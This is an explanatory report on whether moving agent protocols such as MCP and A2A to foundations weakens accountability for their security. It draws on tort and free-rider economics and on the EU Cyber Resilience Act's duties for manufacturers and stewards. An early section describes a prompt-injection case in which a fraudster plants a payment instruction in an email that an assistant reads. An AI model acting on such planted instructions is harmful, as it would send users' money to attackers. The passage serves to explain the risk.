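# Whether Moving Agent Protocols to Foundations Weakens Accountability for Their Security

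## Agent protocols, foundations and the meaning of accountability

An agent protocol is a published set of rules by which an AI agent exchanges messages with tools, data sources or other agents. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step towards a goal and carries it out through other software, for example by searching a mailbox or booking a room. The best-known agent protocol is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024 to connect AI applications to tools and data. In April 2025, Google released Agent2Agent (A2A), which covers messages between agents. Both companies have since given their protocols to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that looks after shared software projects such as Linux and Kubernetes. Many businesses now build on these protocols, but it is unclear who must keep them secure and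 whether the change of owner has made anyone less accountable for doing so.

### What an agent protocol does

A model without tools can only advise. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes the user as the model's hands, opening the calendar and sending the email step by step. Developers could connect models to other software before MCP, but every new data source required its own custom connection, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024). A common protocol replaces these custom connections with one format.

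Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay the plumber's invoice that arrived this morning. The assistant application is connected to two programs, known as MCP servers, one for the mailbox and one for a payment service. Each server sends the application a list of its tools, describing each tool and the inputs it needs. The model reads the user's request alongside these descriptions and picks the mailbox search. The application sends the search to the mail server in the format that MCP prescribes, and the server returns the text of the email. The model finds the amount and account number in that text, and the application calls the payment tool, preferably after asking the user to confirm. Ordinary requests can involve more calls. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) gives the example of a user asking ChatGPT for help preparing for a meeting, which may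 set off calls to a calendar, Slack, email and Google Drive.

A fraudster can try to exploit the same arrangement by putting instructions in the email the model reads, such as a line telling the assistant to pay into a different account. Whether this works depends on the model and on several pieces of software that different people wrote. If the weakness is in one company's own application, only that company's customers are at risk. If it is in the protocol's rules or in code that developers share, an attacker may be able to use the same method against many products, because ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Visual Studio Code all support MCP.

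### The four layers

Software built on an agent protocol has four layers, and a flaw in each one calls for a different person to repair it.

The protocol's specification is a document that defines which messages exist, what they contain and what each side has to check. The software development kits (SDKs) are the official code libraries that implement the specification in a given programming language, so that developers need not write the message handling themselves. A server offers particular tools or data through the protocol, and its author is often a third party, such as the payment company itself or a hobbyist. The client application is the product that the user installs or subscribes to.

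MCP's documents call this last layer the host. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), each host can run several clients, the components that communicate with servers. Under MCP's draft specification, the host enforces security policies and consent requirements and handles the user's authorisation decisions. The confirmation screen in the plumber example therefore belongs to the client application, while a cap on the size of payments would belong to the payment server. According to MCP's official documentation, the protocol governs the exchange of context but not how applications use their models.

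A fix to one layer does not automatically reach the others. When maintainers (the people with authority to accept changes to a project and publish releases) correct the specification, servers already in operation stay the same until their developers update them. Dhamsania (2026) warns in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that older servers may not have kept up with successive changes to the rules for checking who is calling. SDKs can be updated much faster. Kale (2026) reports in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the four top-tier SDKs supported the large revision of 28 July 2026 by the end of the first day. But a corrected SDK protects a server's users only once the server's developer has installed it and put the new version into service.

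### What a foundation is and what a company can transfer

A software foundation is a non-profit that holds a project's shared assets and pays for common services, usually with fees from member companies. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) has hosted MCP since December 2025. It is a directed fund under the Linux Foundation, meaning its money and governance are set aside for one purpose. "Donating a protocol" to a foundation can mean handing over any of four things, and a company may hand over some and keep others.

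Moving a protocol to a foundation can transfer four things. The first is the copyright in the text and code, or a licence to use them. With open-source software this changes little for users, because the existing licence already lets anyone copy, change and sell the code. The second is the trademark, which matters more because its holder decides who may use the project's name. The third is control of the repositories and the accounts that publish new releases, which lets the holder issue fixes. The fourth is the authority to accept or refuse changes to the specification and the SDKs.

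The known transfers differ in what moved. Google transferred the A2A specification, SDKs and developer tooling, according to *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation* (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, 2025). For the AAIF projects, the Linux Foundation told The Stack that it "holds the trademarks and governance" and that project maintainers and steering committees make technical decisions. Not all the repositories have moved. The foundation's *Projects* page lists the code of the agent program goose under a new account with the Agentic AI Foundation's name, while the code of Agent Skills, another Anthropic donation, is still under Anthropic's account.

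The transfer of MCP changed the formal owner of the name far more than it changed who does the work. On the day of the transfer, the Model Context Protocol Blog said, "For MCP little changes". The maintainers who had run the protocol kept making the decisions about it, though boards, charters and voting rights are a separate matter. David Soria Parra, who co-created MCP, was still its lead maintainer and an Anthropic employee in October 2026.

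### The transfers so far

| Date | Project | What it is | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June 2025 | Agent2Agent (A2A) | Protocol for messages between agents | Google | Linux Foundation |
| 9 December 2025 | Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Protocol connecting AI applications to tools and data | Anthropic | AAIF |
| 9 December 2025 | goose | Framework for building and running agents | Block | AAIF |
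| 9 December 2025 | AGENTS.md | Text format for instructions to coding agents | OpenAI | AAIF |
| 17 August 2026 | Agent2Agent (A2A) | As above | Linux Foundation's general portfolio | AAIF |
| 22 October 2026 | Agent Skills | Format for packaging expertise that agents can load | Anthropic | AAIF |
| 22 October 2026 | Open Responses | Specification for sending requests to different companies' models | OpenAI | AAIF |
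| 22 October 2026 | OpenEnv | Framework for environments in which agents train | Hugging Face | AAIF |
| 22 October 2026 | OpenSandbox | Platform for running AI-written code in isolation | Alibaba | AAIF |

The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) announced the three December transfers together when it launched. *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) covers the second move of A2A, which had absorbed IBM's competing Agent Communication Protocol in August 2025. The October additions brought the total to ten projects, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026). The remaining two, agentgateway and Agent Router, manage traffic between agents, models and tools.

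Other projects have moved to the Linux Foundation without joining AAIF's ten. Cisco says in the Linux Foundation's *A2A protocol surpasses 150 organizations* that it contributed AGNTCY, a set of components for agents' directories, identity and messaging. The Agent Name Service followed in November 2026. It lets agents prove who they are, much as a domain name and its certificate do for a website (Rudra, 2026, *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation*). Several items in the table are programs or file formats. MCP and A2A are the clearest cases of protocols that competing companies' products rely on to communicate, and MCP has by far the fuller public record.

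### How widely developers use MCP

*Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of the official MCP SDKs in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from more than 90 million in November 2025. Total downloads passed 5 billion, of which more than 4.5 billion came in the past year. The monthly figures cover the Python, TypeScript, C#, Rust and Ruby SDKs, with gaps in the data for C# and Rust. Downloads are a poor count of users because automated build systems fetch the same library repeatedly. But tool calls from ChatGPT users also grew, reaching 98 times their January level by August 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation.

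The number of servers is harder to establish. The Model Context Protocol Blog reported 10,000 active servers in December 2025. A year later, a third-party catalogue, AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs*, listed 78,140, mostly from the official registry, though it could measure installations for only 24,806 of them. Use is concentrated, with ten listings accounting for about 65% of the installations the catalogue measured over 30 days. A flaw in a leading server or a major SDK could therefore affect far more people than a flaw in a typical server.

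### In what sense the infrastructure is safety-critical

Engineers usually call a system safety-critical when its failure could injure people or cause serious damage. A message format does neither by itself, but MCP and A2A come close to this description because of what people connect to them. Soria Parra and Delimarsky mention an MCP server that directs anything from robot dogs to industrial machines, and Google Cloud and PayPal are extending A2A into shopping, with a companion protocol to authorise the payments. Many other uses are harmless, such as editing a music track by voice. The protocols are therefore safety-critical in some deployments, and those deployments use the same specification and SDKs as the harmless ones.

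The term has no legal force of its own for agent protocols. Anthropic also did not take on a duty when its chief product officer, Mike Krieger, said at the launch of AAIF that MCP was becoming "critical infrastructure for AI". Legal duties depend on the roles and products that each statute defines, such as the "steward" of open-source software in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

### Three parts of accountability

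Accountability for security can mean a duty set in advance, liability after harm, or the practical power to fix.

A duty set in advance obliges someone to act before anything goes wrong, such as by testing a product, repairing known flaws by a deadline or reporting attacks. It may come from a statute or a contract, and a regulator can enforce a statutory duty before anyone is harmed. Liability after harm lets an injured person claim compensation if they can show damage, a link between the damage and someone's conduct or product, and a defendant whom the law holds responsible. The practical power to fix is the ability to change the specification, publish a new SDK, shut down a server or send an update to users' devices. Someone can have this power without any legal obligation.

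The parts of accountability can easily fall to different people. If the plumber's customer loses €2,000 to a forged instruction, the seller of the assistant has a contract with that customer and can add a confirmation screen overnight. A volunteer whom the customer could never identify may have written the payment server. If a careless default in an SDK caused the problem, the SDK's maintainers can fix it for everyone, but they have sold the customer nothing. The foundation owns the protocol's name and may have had no part in writing the code.

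Dilution is a fall in duty, liability or incentive to fix flaws that would not have occurred if the donor, the company that gave the protocol away, had kept it. A responsibility gap is a foreseeable harm that no party has an enforceable duty to prevent, repair or compensate for. Either can occur without the other. If Anthropic owed nothing to users of third-party servers before December 2025 and owes them nothing now, those users may face a gap, but the transfer did not create it. A donor's duties might also shrink while the seller of the client application remains fully liable, which would be dilution without a gap. A complaint that nobody is responsible for MCP's security therefore does not show that the foundation is to blame unless it compares the current position with the one before the transfer.

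### The two positions

The case that transfers weaken accountability is that they make it easier for the richest and best-informed party to withdraw its help, and no equally strong party takes its place. For MCP, that party is Anthropic, which designed the protocol, employs its lead maintainer and has far greater resources than the small firms and volunteers who write many of the servers. Expertise is also scarce. Justin Cappos, a professor at New York University, counts effective MCP security among "the biggest open security problems today", as quoted in NYU's *The Linux Foundation expands Agentic AI push with third major project*. While Anthropic owned the protocol, customers and regulators had one obvious company to press when something broke. On the day of the transfer, Anthropic promised to keep investing in MCP and maintaining core infrastructure, but it named no sum, period or standard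 of security. The Linux Foundation does not dictate MCP's technical direction.

Some commentators see responsibility moving towards weaker parties. Kale, who builds agent systems on MCP, argues that the July 2026 specification shifts enforcement from the protocol to the endpoints and developers of the companies that use it. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) summarises a similar judgement by the security company Akamai that the revision removes some risks in the protocol itself and makes a stronger method of authorisation mandatory, but leaves developers and platform operators with more to guard. Both describe a design change that Anthropic could have made as owner, so it is weak evidence that the transfer diluted accountability unless the transfer made the change more likely.

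Defenders of the transfers reply that the duties always lay with those who sell products, such as assistants or payment services. These sellers have customers, unlike a free specification, and are responsible for what they choose to build in. Anthropic is still one of them. Its *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) announced new MCP features in the company's own products almost a year after the donation, so a serious flaw in the protocol would still hurt its business.

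Defenders add that neutral governance brings more scrutiny. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) had more than 250 members by August 2026, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). They include direct competitors, which have their own engineers and little reason to hide one another's mistakes. But membership is only a rough sign of scrutiny, since a company can pay its fee without reviewing any code. MCP has also gained a formal rule that a feature can't be removed until at least twelve months after it is deprecated. AAIF presents this as a guarantee of stability for businesses, but it could also leave a risky feature in place for longer. In its post on A2A, the foundation argues for neutral governance mostly because it frees the protocol from a single vendor's product decisions, which is more a commercial benefit than a security one.

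Much of the disagreement is about what Anthropic owed as the owner of MCP, apart from what it owes as the seller of Claude. If owning a free protocol carried no legal duty, the transfer could not have removed one, and only the incentive to fix security flaws remains in dispute. If ownership did carry duties, it matters whether the foundation took them on.

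## What economic and ethical theory predicts about shared responsibility

A protocol's owner may have reasons to repair it even if no law requires it, and transferring the protocol to a foundation could weaken those reasons. Economists and philosophers have long studied similar situations, such as accidents that several people could have prevented and organisations in which no single official made the decision. Several of their arguments are relevant to a protocol held by a foundation, but they do not all lead to the same conclusion, and the protocol only partly meets their assumptions.

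### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should usually place the cost of an accident on the "least-cost avoider", whoever can prevent it most cheaply. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) explain that the aim is to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. If bargaining were free, it would not matter for this purpose where the law put the loss, because the people affected would strike a deal with the cheapest avoider. In practice, they have to find one another, agree a price and deal with freeloaders who want the benefit without paying. The law should therefore put the loss on the likely cheapest avoider from the start. If nobody can tell who that is, Calabresi and Melamed would put it on the party that can most easily get the cheapest avoider to act.

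For an agent protocol, the cheapest avoider, meaning the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost, depends on which layer contains the flaw. It may be the seller of the client application if a confirmation screen is missing, or an SDK's maintainers if a default is careless. Trademark ownership does not matter in either case. Transferring the protocol to a foundation changes who the cheapest avoider is only if the people and the release accounts move too, and MCP's maintainers stayed in place. If it is unclear who could have prevented a harm, the fallback rule points to the large sellers of client applications, which can pay for a repair and press for one through the foundation.

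The rule works less well when the parties do not know which of them is the cheapest avoider. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) models accidents that either of two parties could prevent alone, where neither knows the other's costs. When one party takes care, both are less likely to be liable, so each has a reason to leave the work to the other, and both do too little. An SDK maintainer and an integrator (a business that builds the SDK into its own product) could be in this position over a malicious message that either could filter out. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa find that fines for breaking a rule of conduct work better than liability, because a fine applies whether or not an accident follows. But they assume an ideal regulator and leave out problems such as capture by industry.

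### Who has a reason to pay: an illustrative example

The party that can repair a flaw most cheaply may still lose money by doing so. Suppose, with illustrative figures, that fixing a flaw upstream, in an SDK's shared code, would cost €500,000. Without that fix, 200 integrators would each spend €20,000 on a workaround, or €4 million in all. The fix would save the group €3.5 million, but no one is legally obliged to make it. Suppose also that the donor bears workaround costs in proportion to its share of downstream use, so a donor with a 30% share bears the costs of 60 integrators.

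| Donor's share of use | Donor's saving from the fix | Saving minus €500,000 cost | Does the donor fix the flaw alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | €1.2 million | +€700,000 | Yes |
| 12.5% | €500,000 | €0 | Indifferent |
| 10% | €400,000 | −€100,000 | No |

Who owns the protocol does not affect the calculation. A company with 30% of use gains €700,000 from the fix, and one with 10% loses €100,000, whether the company owns the protocol or has given it away. A donor will lose interest in repairs if its own products stop relying on the protocol, but it would also have lost interest as the owner.

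Ownership can still matter indirectly. An owner may get more bad publicity when its protocol fails, and if avoiding this is worth more than €100,000 to the company with 10%, it will pay for the fix. A former owner may also have to persuade other companies' maintainers to accept its repair. The donor with 30% could spend almost €700,000 on persuasion before the repair stopped being worthwhile. A donor with 13% would save €520,000, so it could spend only €20,000.

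### Sharing the cost among members

Foundation members can pool their money to pay for the fix. Five members with 10% of use each could pay €100,000 apiece, and each would gain €300,000. But a member that refuses while the other four pay €125,000 each keeps its whole saving of €400,000. Any two of the five could profitably pay for the fix, so each can hope that two others will. Pooling is even harder when use is spread across many integrators. If the 200 integrators are all the same size, at least 25 of them would have to contribute their entire expected savings to cover the cost.

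Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* shows that when reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, the rest free ride, and the system ends up less reliable than would be best for the group. When reliability depends on the weakest contribution, the party with the lowest ratio sets the level, and adding participants makes the system less reliable. Protocols partly fit both cases, because one good repair to an SDK can serve everyone but each server's developer has to install it. A foundation can raise money for the repair, but neither it nor a corporate owner can make thousands of developers install it.

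In Varian's analysis, a party that moves first can sometimes commit to doing nothing and leave the work to someone who cares less about the result, so reliability stays the same or falls. A donation could act as such a commitment if the donor withdrew its engineers and gave up its power to publish releases. Anthropic has not withdrawn from MCP in this way.

Free riding can also occur among the people who do the work. Bengt Holmström proved in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that a team cannot get the best effort from all its members merely by dividing up what it earns. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the assumptions that the team has at least two members, effort is costly to them, only the total output is visible, and the members receive exactly that output between them. For the best result, each member would have to receive the full value of any extra output they produce,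 but the team has only that output to divide among all of them. In a team of ten with equal shares, a member whose work adds €1,000 receives €100, so they will not do it if the effort costs them €300. Other ways of dividing the output also fail. Nobody can see who slacked, so a shortfall must reduce every member's pay by enough to deter each of them from slacking, and these deductions add up to more than the lost output.

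The team can escape the problem if it is willing to give up money. Each member gets a fixed payment if output reaches the target and nothing if it falls short, and someone outside the team can keep whatever isn't paid out. A company can do this with its employees' bonuses, and a foundation could do it with fees collected in advance, though the companies paying those fees may also employ the engineers. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) showed that the scheme is less dependable when members dislike risk.

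Holmström's result fits open-source work imperfectly. Each member gets the full benefit of a protocol's security, rather than a share of it as with earnings. Anyone can also see who wrote a change to public code. It is much harder to see how carefully a reviewer checked it, so the theory is more worrying for security review than for writing code.

### When the liable party cannot pay

Liability can make up for a weak incentive only if the liable party has enough to lose. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) models someone who can reduce the chance of an accident by taking care but whose assets are smaller than the harm. The best level of care minimises x + p(x)L, where x is the cost of care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, and L the loss. A person with assets of y cannot lose more than y, however large L is, so someone with $30,000 treats liability for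 $100,000 as if it were for $30,000.

Suppose this person could spend $5,000 to cut the chance of the accident from 20% to 10%. Expected harm would fall by $10,000, so the precaution is worth taking. Under strict liability, where people pay for harm even if they were careful, their expected bill falls only from $6,000 to $3,000, so they don't take it. Under a negligence rule, where only careless people pay, spending the $5,000 removes the $6,000 bill, so they do. Shavell shows that, beyond this example, the problem is smaller under negligence rules, although people with very few assets take no care under either rule.

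If a transfer moved liability from a rich donor to a thinly funded foundation, as some earlier foundations were, liability would become a weaker deterrent. This assumes that the donor was liable in the first place. Fines may not make up the difference, since the EU's Cyber Resilience Act exempts open-source stewards from them. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish defendants who cannot pay from those who cannot be found, and an anonymous volunteer who writes an MCP server may be both.

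Shavell discusses several remedies, including compulsory insurance, minimum assets and direct safety regulation. Insurance can make customers less careful if insurers cannot observe how much care they take. Another remedy extends liability to parties that have assets and can control the injurer's actions. A donor that still directs the maintainers' work could be liable under this approach, but the case for holding it liable weakens as real control passes to others.

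### The problem of many hands

Even in a well-funded organisation, it can be hard to find anyone who is responsible for a particular decision. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. He argued for personal responsibility and rejected the usual answers of blaming the person at the top or the whole group. To be responsible, according to Thompson (2017) in *Designing Responsibility*, a person must have helped cause the outcome by an act or omission, and must not have acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance does not excuse officials who should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. They also cannot excuse themselves by saying that someone else would have done the same, because every official involved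 could say so.

A maintainer who approved a careless default in an SDK might say that any other reviewer would have passed it, or that the foundation had a security team to catch it. Moving a protocol to a foundation makes these excuses easier if it brings in reviewers from several companies without settling who decides. But the problem exists inside companies too, and one of Thompson's examples is an oil company after a spill. A public record of who approved each change may even make responsibility easier to trace in a foundation's project than in a company's internal one. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, argue that claims of an "in principle" shortfall in individual responsibility are hasty.

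Thompson proposes naming overseers in advance, who must watch for structural faults and either correct them or recommend changes. They should be independent and knowledgeable, which is difficult because much of the necessary knowledge comes from working inside the organisation. In a protocol foundation, maintainers know the code but may work for member companies, while the foundation's staff depend on those companies' fees. In a related argument, the economists Li and Schnedler (2024) argue in *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* that naming one person can solve a free-rider problem.

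### The case for a neutral owner

A company may hesitate to improve a protocol that a rival controls. It would have to spend money fitting its products to the protocol, and the rival could later change the rules to the company's disadvantage. Economists call this risk hold-up. Suppose that in the earlier example the owner and a rival each have 10% of use. The owner will not pay €500,000 alone, and the rival will not invest in a competitor's property. Under a foundation, they could each pay €250,000 and each gain €150,000. If they did, the transfer would have made the protocol safer.

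*Igniting Innovation* (Yue and Nagle, 2025) tested the hold-up theory on PyTorch, a machine-learning framework that Meta moved to the Linux Foundation in September 2022. PyTorch was already open source, so the move changed who controlled it but not who could use it. Participation by outside companies rose by about 25% and stayed higher, while Meta's eventually fell. The increase came from chip makers, whose products have to keep working with PyTorch. Companies that only used the framework contributed no more than before.

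This is good evidence that neutral control attracts some companies, but weaker evidence that it improves security, because Yue and Nagle counted contributions of all kinds. Meta had made over 70% of the code changes in their data, against about 7% for the 72 main outside companies. If the outsiders' code changes also rose by a quarter, a fall of less than 3% in Meta's would cancel the gain. Nagle's laboratory receives money from the Linux Foundation, which had no role in the study's design or analysis. The findings suggest that moving an agent protocol to a foundation would bring more help from companies that must keep their products compatible, but little extra from ordinary integrators.

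Defenders of foundations also worry that liability would reduce the supply of free code. In Shavell's model, people should engage in a risky activity only if its benefit exceeds the cost of care plus the expected harm. But the maintainer of a free library receives very little of the benefit. Someone who values maintaining it at €1,000 a year will stop if liability costs them €2,000, even if the library saves other people millions. Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that requirements to hold assets or insurance may similarly keep out people with few assets whose activities are worthwhile. This is a good reason to protect volunteers, but a much weaker one to protect a donor that pays its engineers and sells products built on the protocol.

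### When theory predicts dilution

The effect of dilution on incentives can be shown by comparing when the donor would fix a flaw before and after the transfer. Let s be the donor's share of use, L the total downstream cost without a fix, and C the cost of the fix. Let O be what the donor would lose from a flaw only because it is the owner, such as damages or reputation, and K the extra cost of getting a repair accepted after the transfer. An owner acting alone fixes the flaw if sL + O is greater than C. After the transfer, the donor fixes it only if sL is greater than C + K. The transfer stops the donor from fixing the flaw when only the first condition holds.

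With the earlier figures (O at €150,000 and K at zero), a donor with 10% of use would fix the flaw as owner, because it would save €550,000 by spending €500,000. It would not fix the flaw after the transfer, when it would save only €400,000. A donor with 30% would fix it either way, and a donor with 5% would not fix it even as owner. The transfer therefore changes the outcome only for donors with between 8.75% and 12.5% of use. A higher K would raise the top of that range. A donor above the range might still shed a legal liability, which is also dilution, but it would keep repairing the protocol to avoid its own losses.

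The protocol becomes less secure only if nobody else steps in. That is most likely when use is spread across many small integrators, the foundation has little money or legal exposure, and no named person has to find and fix flaws. It is much less likely when two or three large members would each lose heavily from a flaw, or when the foundation has already collected the money for repairs. For MCP, SDK downloads are not enough to determine s, because they do not measure how much use runs through Anthropic's own products. The legal part of O depends on what the law required of Anthropic as the protocol's owner.

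## How the Cyber Resilience Act divides duties between manufacturers and stewards

The Cyber Resilience Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), is an EU law on the cybersecurity of hardware and software. It gives most duties to manufacturers, who market digital products under their own names, and far fewer to open-source software stewards, which sustain free software without selling it. The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024, but most of its duties apply only from 11 December 2027. That is two years after Anthropic donated MCP, so the donation did not end any duty that already applied, though it could change who has which duties from that date.

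The Act's wording leaves room for argument about free software, and the European Commission published guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026. The guidance is non-binding, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, the Commission has approved the text, numbered C(2026) 5252, but will formally adopt it only when all the language versions are ready.

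The European Commission had already explained its reasoning on open-source software in a consultation draft of 3 March 2026, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026). The final text has the same main tests for control, free versions and monetisation, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The draft's worked examples on open-source software do not cover agent protocols, so applying them to MCP means reasoning from the closest cases.

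### Who counts as a manufacturer or a steward

Under Article 3, a manufacturer is a person or organisation that develops a digital product, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name or trademark, even if the product is free. But manufacturers owe duties only for products they place on the market, which means supplying them in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. For free software, the main difficulty is deciding what counts as commercial.

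Recital 15 lists signs of commercial activity besides charging a price for the software: charging more for technical support than it costs to provide, using the software as a platform for selling other services, and requiring users to hand over personal data for purposes unrelated to security or compatibility. Donations can also count if they exceed the supplier's costs and the supplier intends to make a profit. Recital 18 narrows the test for open-source software. Supplying it is not a commercial activity if the manufacturer does not monetise it, regardless of how regular the releases are or who paid for the work. A component meant for other companies' products is on the market only if its original manufacturer monetises it. Recitals are not binding on their own, but courts use them to interpret unclear terms in an EU law's articles.

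Article 3(14) defines a steward as a legal person, other than a manufacturer, with the purpose of providing sustained support for particular open-source products and which ensures their viability. The products must be intended for commercial activities, such as use inside something that another company sells. The definition excludes individual volunteers. Recital 19 covers both foundations and businesses that develop and publish open-source software, so a company can be a steward. Support can mean hosting the code, governing the project or steering its development.

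Both roles depend on who is responsible for the software. In the Commission's draft, that is whoever publishes it and has "primary control" over its development, releases and distribution. People who contribute code without controlling releases, the roadmap or governance have no duties for it. Permission to add changes to the repository does not make someone responsible either, so a bank whose engineer can approve fixes to an SDK does not thereby become its steward.

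The Commission applies these tests to each piece of software separately. A company that gives away a database program and sells a nearly identical edition with technical support is the manufacturer of the paid edition. It also has a steward's duties for the free edition, as Orrick confirms for the final guidance. An individual who did the same would have no duties for the free edition.

Free software can also be commercial because of what its publisher sells through it. The draft's examples are a marketplace app in which users buy goods and a free VPN app (which routes internet traffic through another server) in which users can pay for extra servers. Both are on the market. By contrast, a company that publishes a free JavaScript library and builds it into a product it sells is only the library's steward. The examples suggest that customers have to pay through the free software itself, and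 that making a paid product better or cheaper to build is not enough.

Non-profits can monetise open-source software directly without becoming its manufacturer, as long as they use all earnings after costs for not-for-profit objectives. The draft's example is a free browser that earns money from search engines. A company with the same browser and search contracts would be a manufacturer.

### Where the steward category came from

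The Commission's original proposal of September 2022 had no steward category. It excluded open-source software only if developers supplied it outside a commercial activity. Foundations objected that offering paid support or a hosted platform could make them commercial suppliers, with the same duties as a company selling a finished product. They then helped to revise the text, according to TechRadar's *Open source foundations unite on common standards for EU’s Cyber Resilience Act*. Mike Milinkovich, executive director of the Eclipse Foundation, said afterwards that "the process worked, and the open source community was listened to".

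Legislators gave foundations a few duties of their own rather than exempting them completely, and left the expensive duties with companies that sell products. This lighter treatment is therefore deliberate, although a company that publishes free code can also receive it.

### The duties compared

| | Manufacturer (Articles 13 and 14) | Steward (Article 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Secure development | Assess the product's risks and meet the Act's essential cybersecurity requirements | Adopt and document a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development |
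| Repairing vulnerabilities | Repair them throughout a support period, normally at least five years | Cover repairs in the policy; no minimum period |
| Reporting vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting | Report every one it becomes aware of in its products | Report to the extent that it takes part in development |
| Reporting severe security incidents | Report every one that affects its products' security | Report those affecting systems it provides for development |
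| Dealing with authorities | Show that the product complies; correct, withdraw or recall it if ordered | Cooperate on request and hand over the policy |
| CE mark, which signals conformity with EU rules | Must affix it | May not affix it |
| Maximum fine for breaking these duties | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | None |

A steward's main duty is to have a policy and keep evidence of it. The policy must explain how the project documents and repairs vulnerabilities, and it must encourage developers to share information about them. It does not have to guarantee a result, so a steward with a sensible policy might still be complying with the Act even if volunteers left a serious flaw in a library open for months. The manufacturer of a product with the same flaw would have to repair it without delay.

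Under the Commission's draft, a steward's reporting duties depend on the help it gives a project. An organisation that only manages the project's brand, rules, events or donations does not have to report anything, but if it learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw, it should tell the maintainers and consider a voluntary report. An organisation that runs the project's repositories or creates its signing keys must report severe incidents on those systems. An organisation that supplies engineering resources, for example by employing developers, managing releases or handling security patches, must report exploited vulnerabilities. The Eclipse Foundation already uses this scale in version 2.0 of its white paper for stewards, as Rico explains in *Update to the Stewards white paper*.

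This arrangement gives foundations a reason not to hire security engineers, because doing so brings a reporting duty that they would otherwise avoid. The duty is a small burden compared with the cost of the engineers, and there is no fine for breaching it, so it is unlikely to decide a foundation's budget. But the least involved stewards also owe authorities the least information.

### What an authority can order a steward to do

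National market surveillance authorities supervise stewards as well as manufacturers. An authority can ask a steward to help reduce the risk from its software, and can demand the steward's written policy if it gives reasons. Under Article 52, an authority that finds a breach of Article 24 must require the steward to take all appropriate corrective action. It could, for example, order a foundation to write a missing vulnerability policy or submit an overdue report.

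An authority probably could not order a steward to make a particular repair. The corrective action in Article 52 relates to the steward's own obligations, and Article 24 does not require a steward to fix code. The duty to cooperate is somewhat broader, because its purpose is to reduce the software's risks, but it would be a weak basis for ordering maintainers to rewrite an SDK. Many foundations also leave technical decisions to their projects, so a steward might be unable to carry out such an order.

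Article 64 exempts stewards from administrative fines for any breach of the Act, including ignoring an order, and Recital 120 adds that EU member states should not impose other financial penalties instead. Manufacturers can be fined, a difference that heise's *Cyber Resilience Act* also highlights. Authorities can also restrict sales of a manufacturer's product or order its recall, but those powers would achieve little against a free library that is not on the market in the Act's sense and that thousands of developers have already copied.

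Enforcement is weaker still when the steward is outside the EU. The Act's definition of a steward has no location test, so an American foundation can be one if its software is intended for commercial use in Europe. A manufacturer outside the EU often sells through an importer, which has its own duties and which authorities can reach, but a foreign steward has no importer because nobody is placing its free software on the market. If the Linux Foundation, which is American, did not answer an authority, the authority would have to rely on publicity or on pressure from the foundation's European members.

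Anthropic is also American, and as the steward of its own SDKs it would have been exempt from fines. But it sells other products in the EU and has to deal with the same authorities over them, which gives it a practical reason to answer their letters. A foundation with nothing to sell may lack that reason. The authorities could not, however, use fines relating to Anthropic's other products to punish it for ignoring a steward's duties.

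### When reporting begins

Manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, but stewards do not have to do so until 11 December 2027. The reporting rules are in Article 14, which applies directly only to manufacturers. Article 71 gives the whole of Article 14 the earlier date, but stewards owe reports only because Article 24 extends parts of Article 14 to them, and Article 24 does not apply until the later date.

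The *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026), from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), reaches the same conclusion. OpenSSF is part of the Linux Foundation and so has an interest in the later date, but the structure of the Act supports its reading.

A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours after it learns of an exploited vulnerability and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. If the seller of an assistant learned at noon on a Monday that criminals were exploiting an SDK flaw in its app, the early warning would be due by noon on Tuesday and the fuller notification by noon on Thursday. Under Article 69, these duties also cover products already on the market before December 2027.

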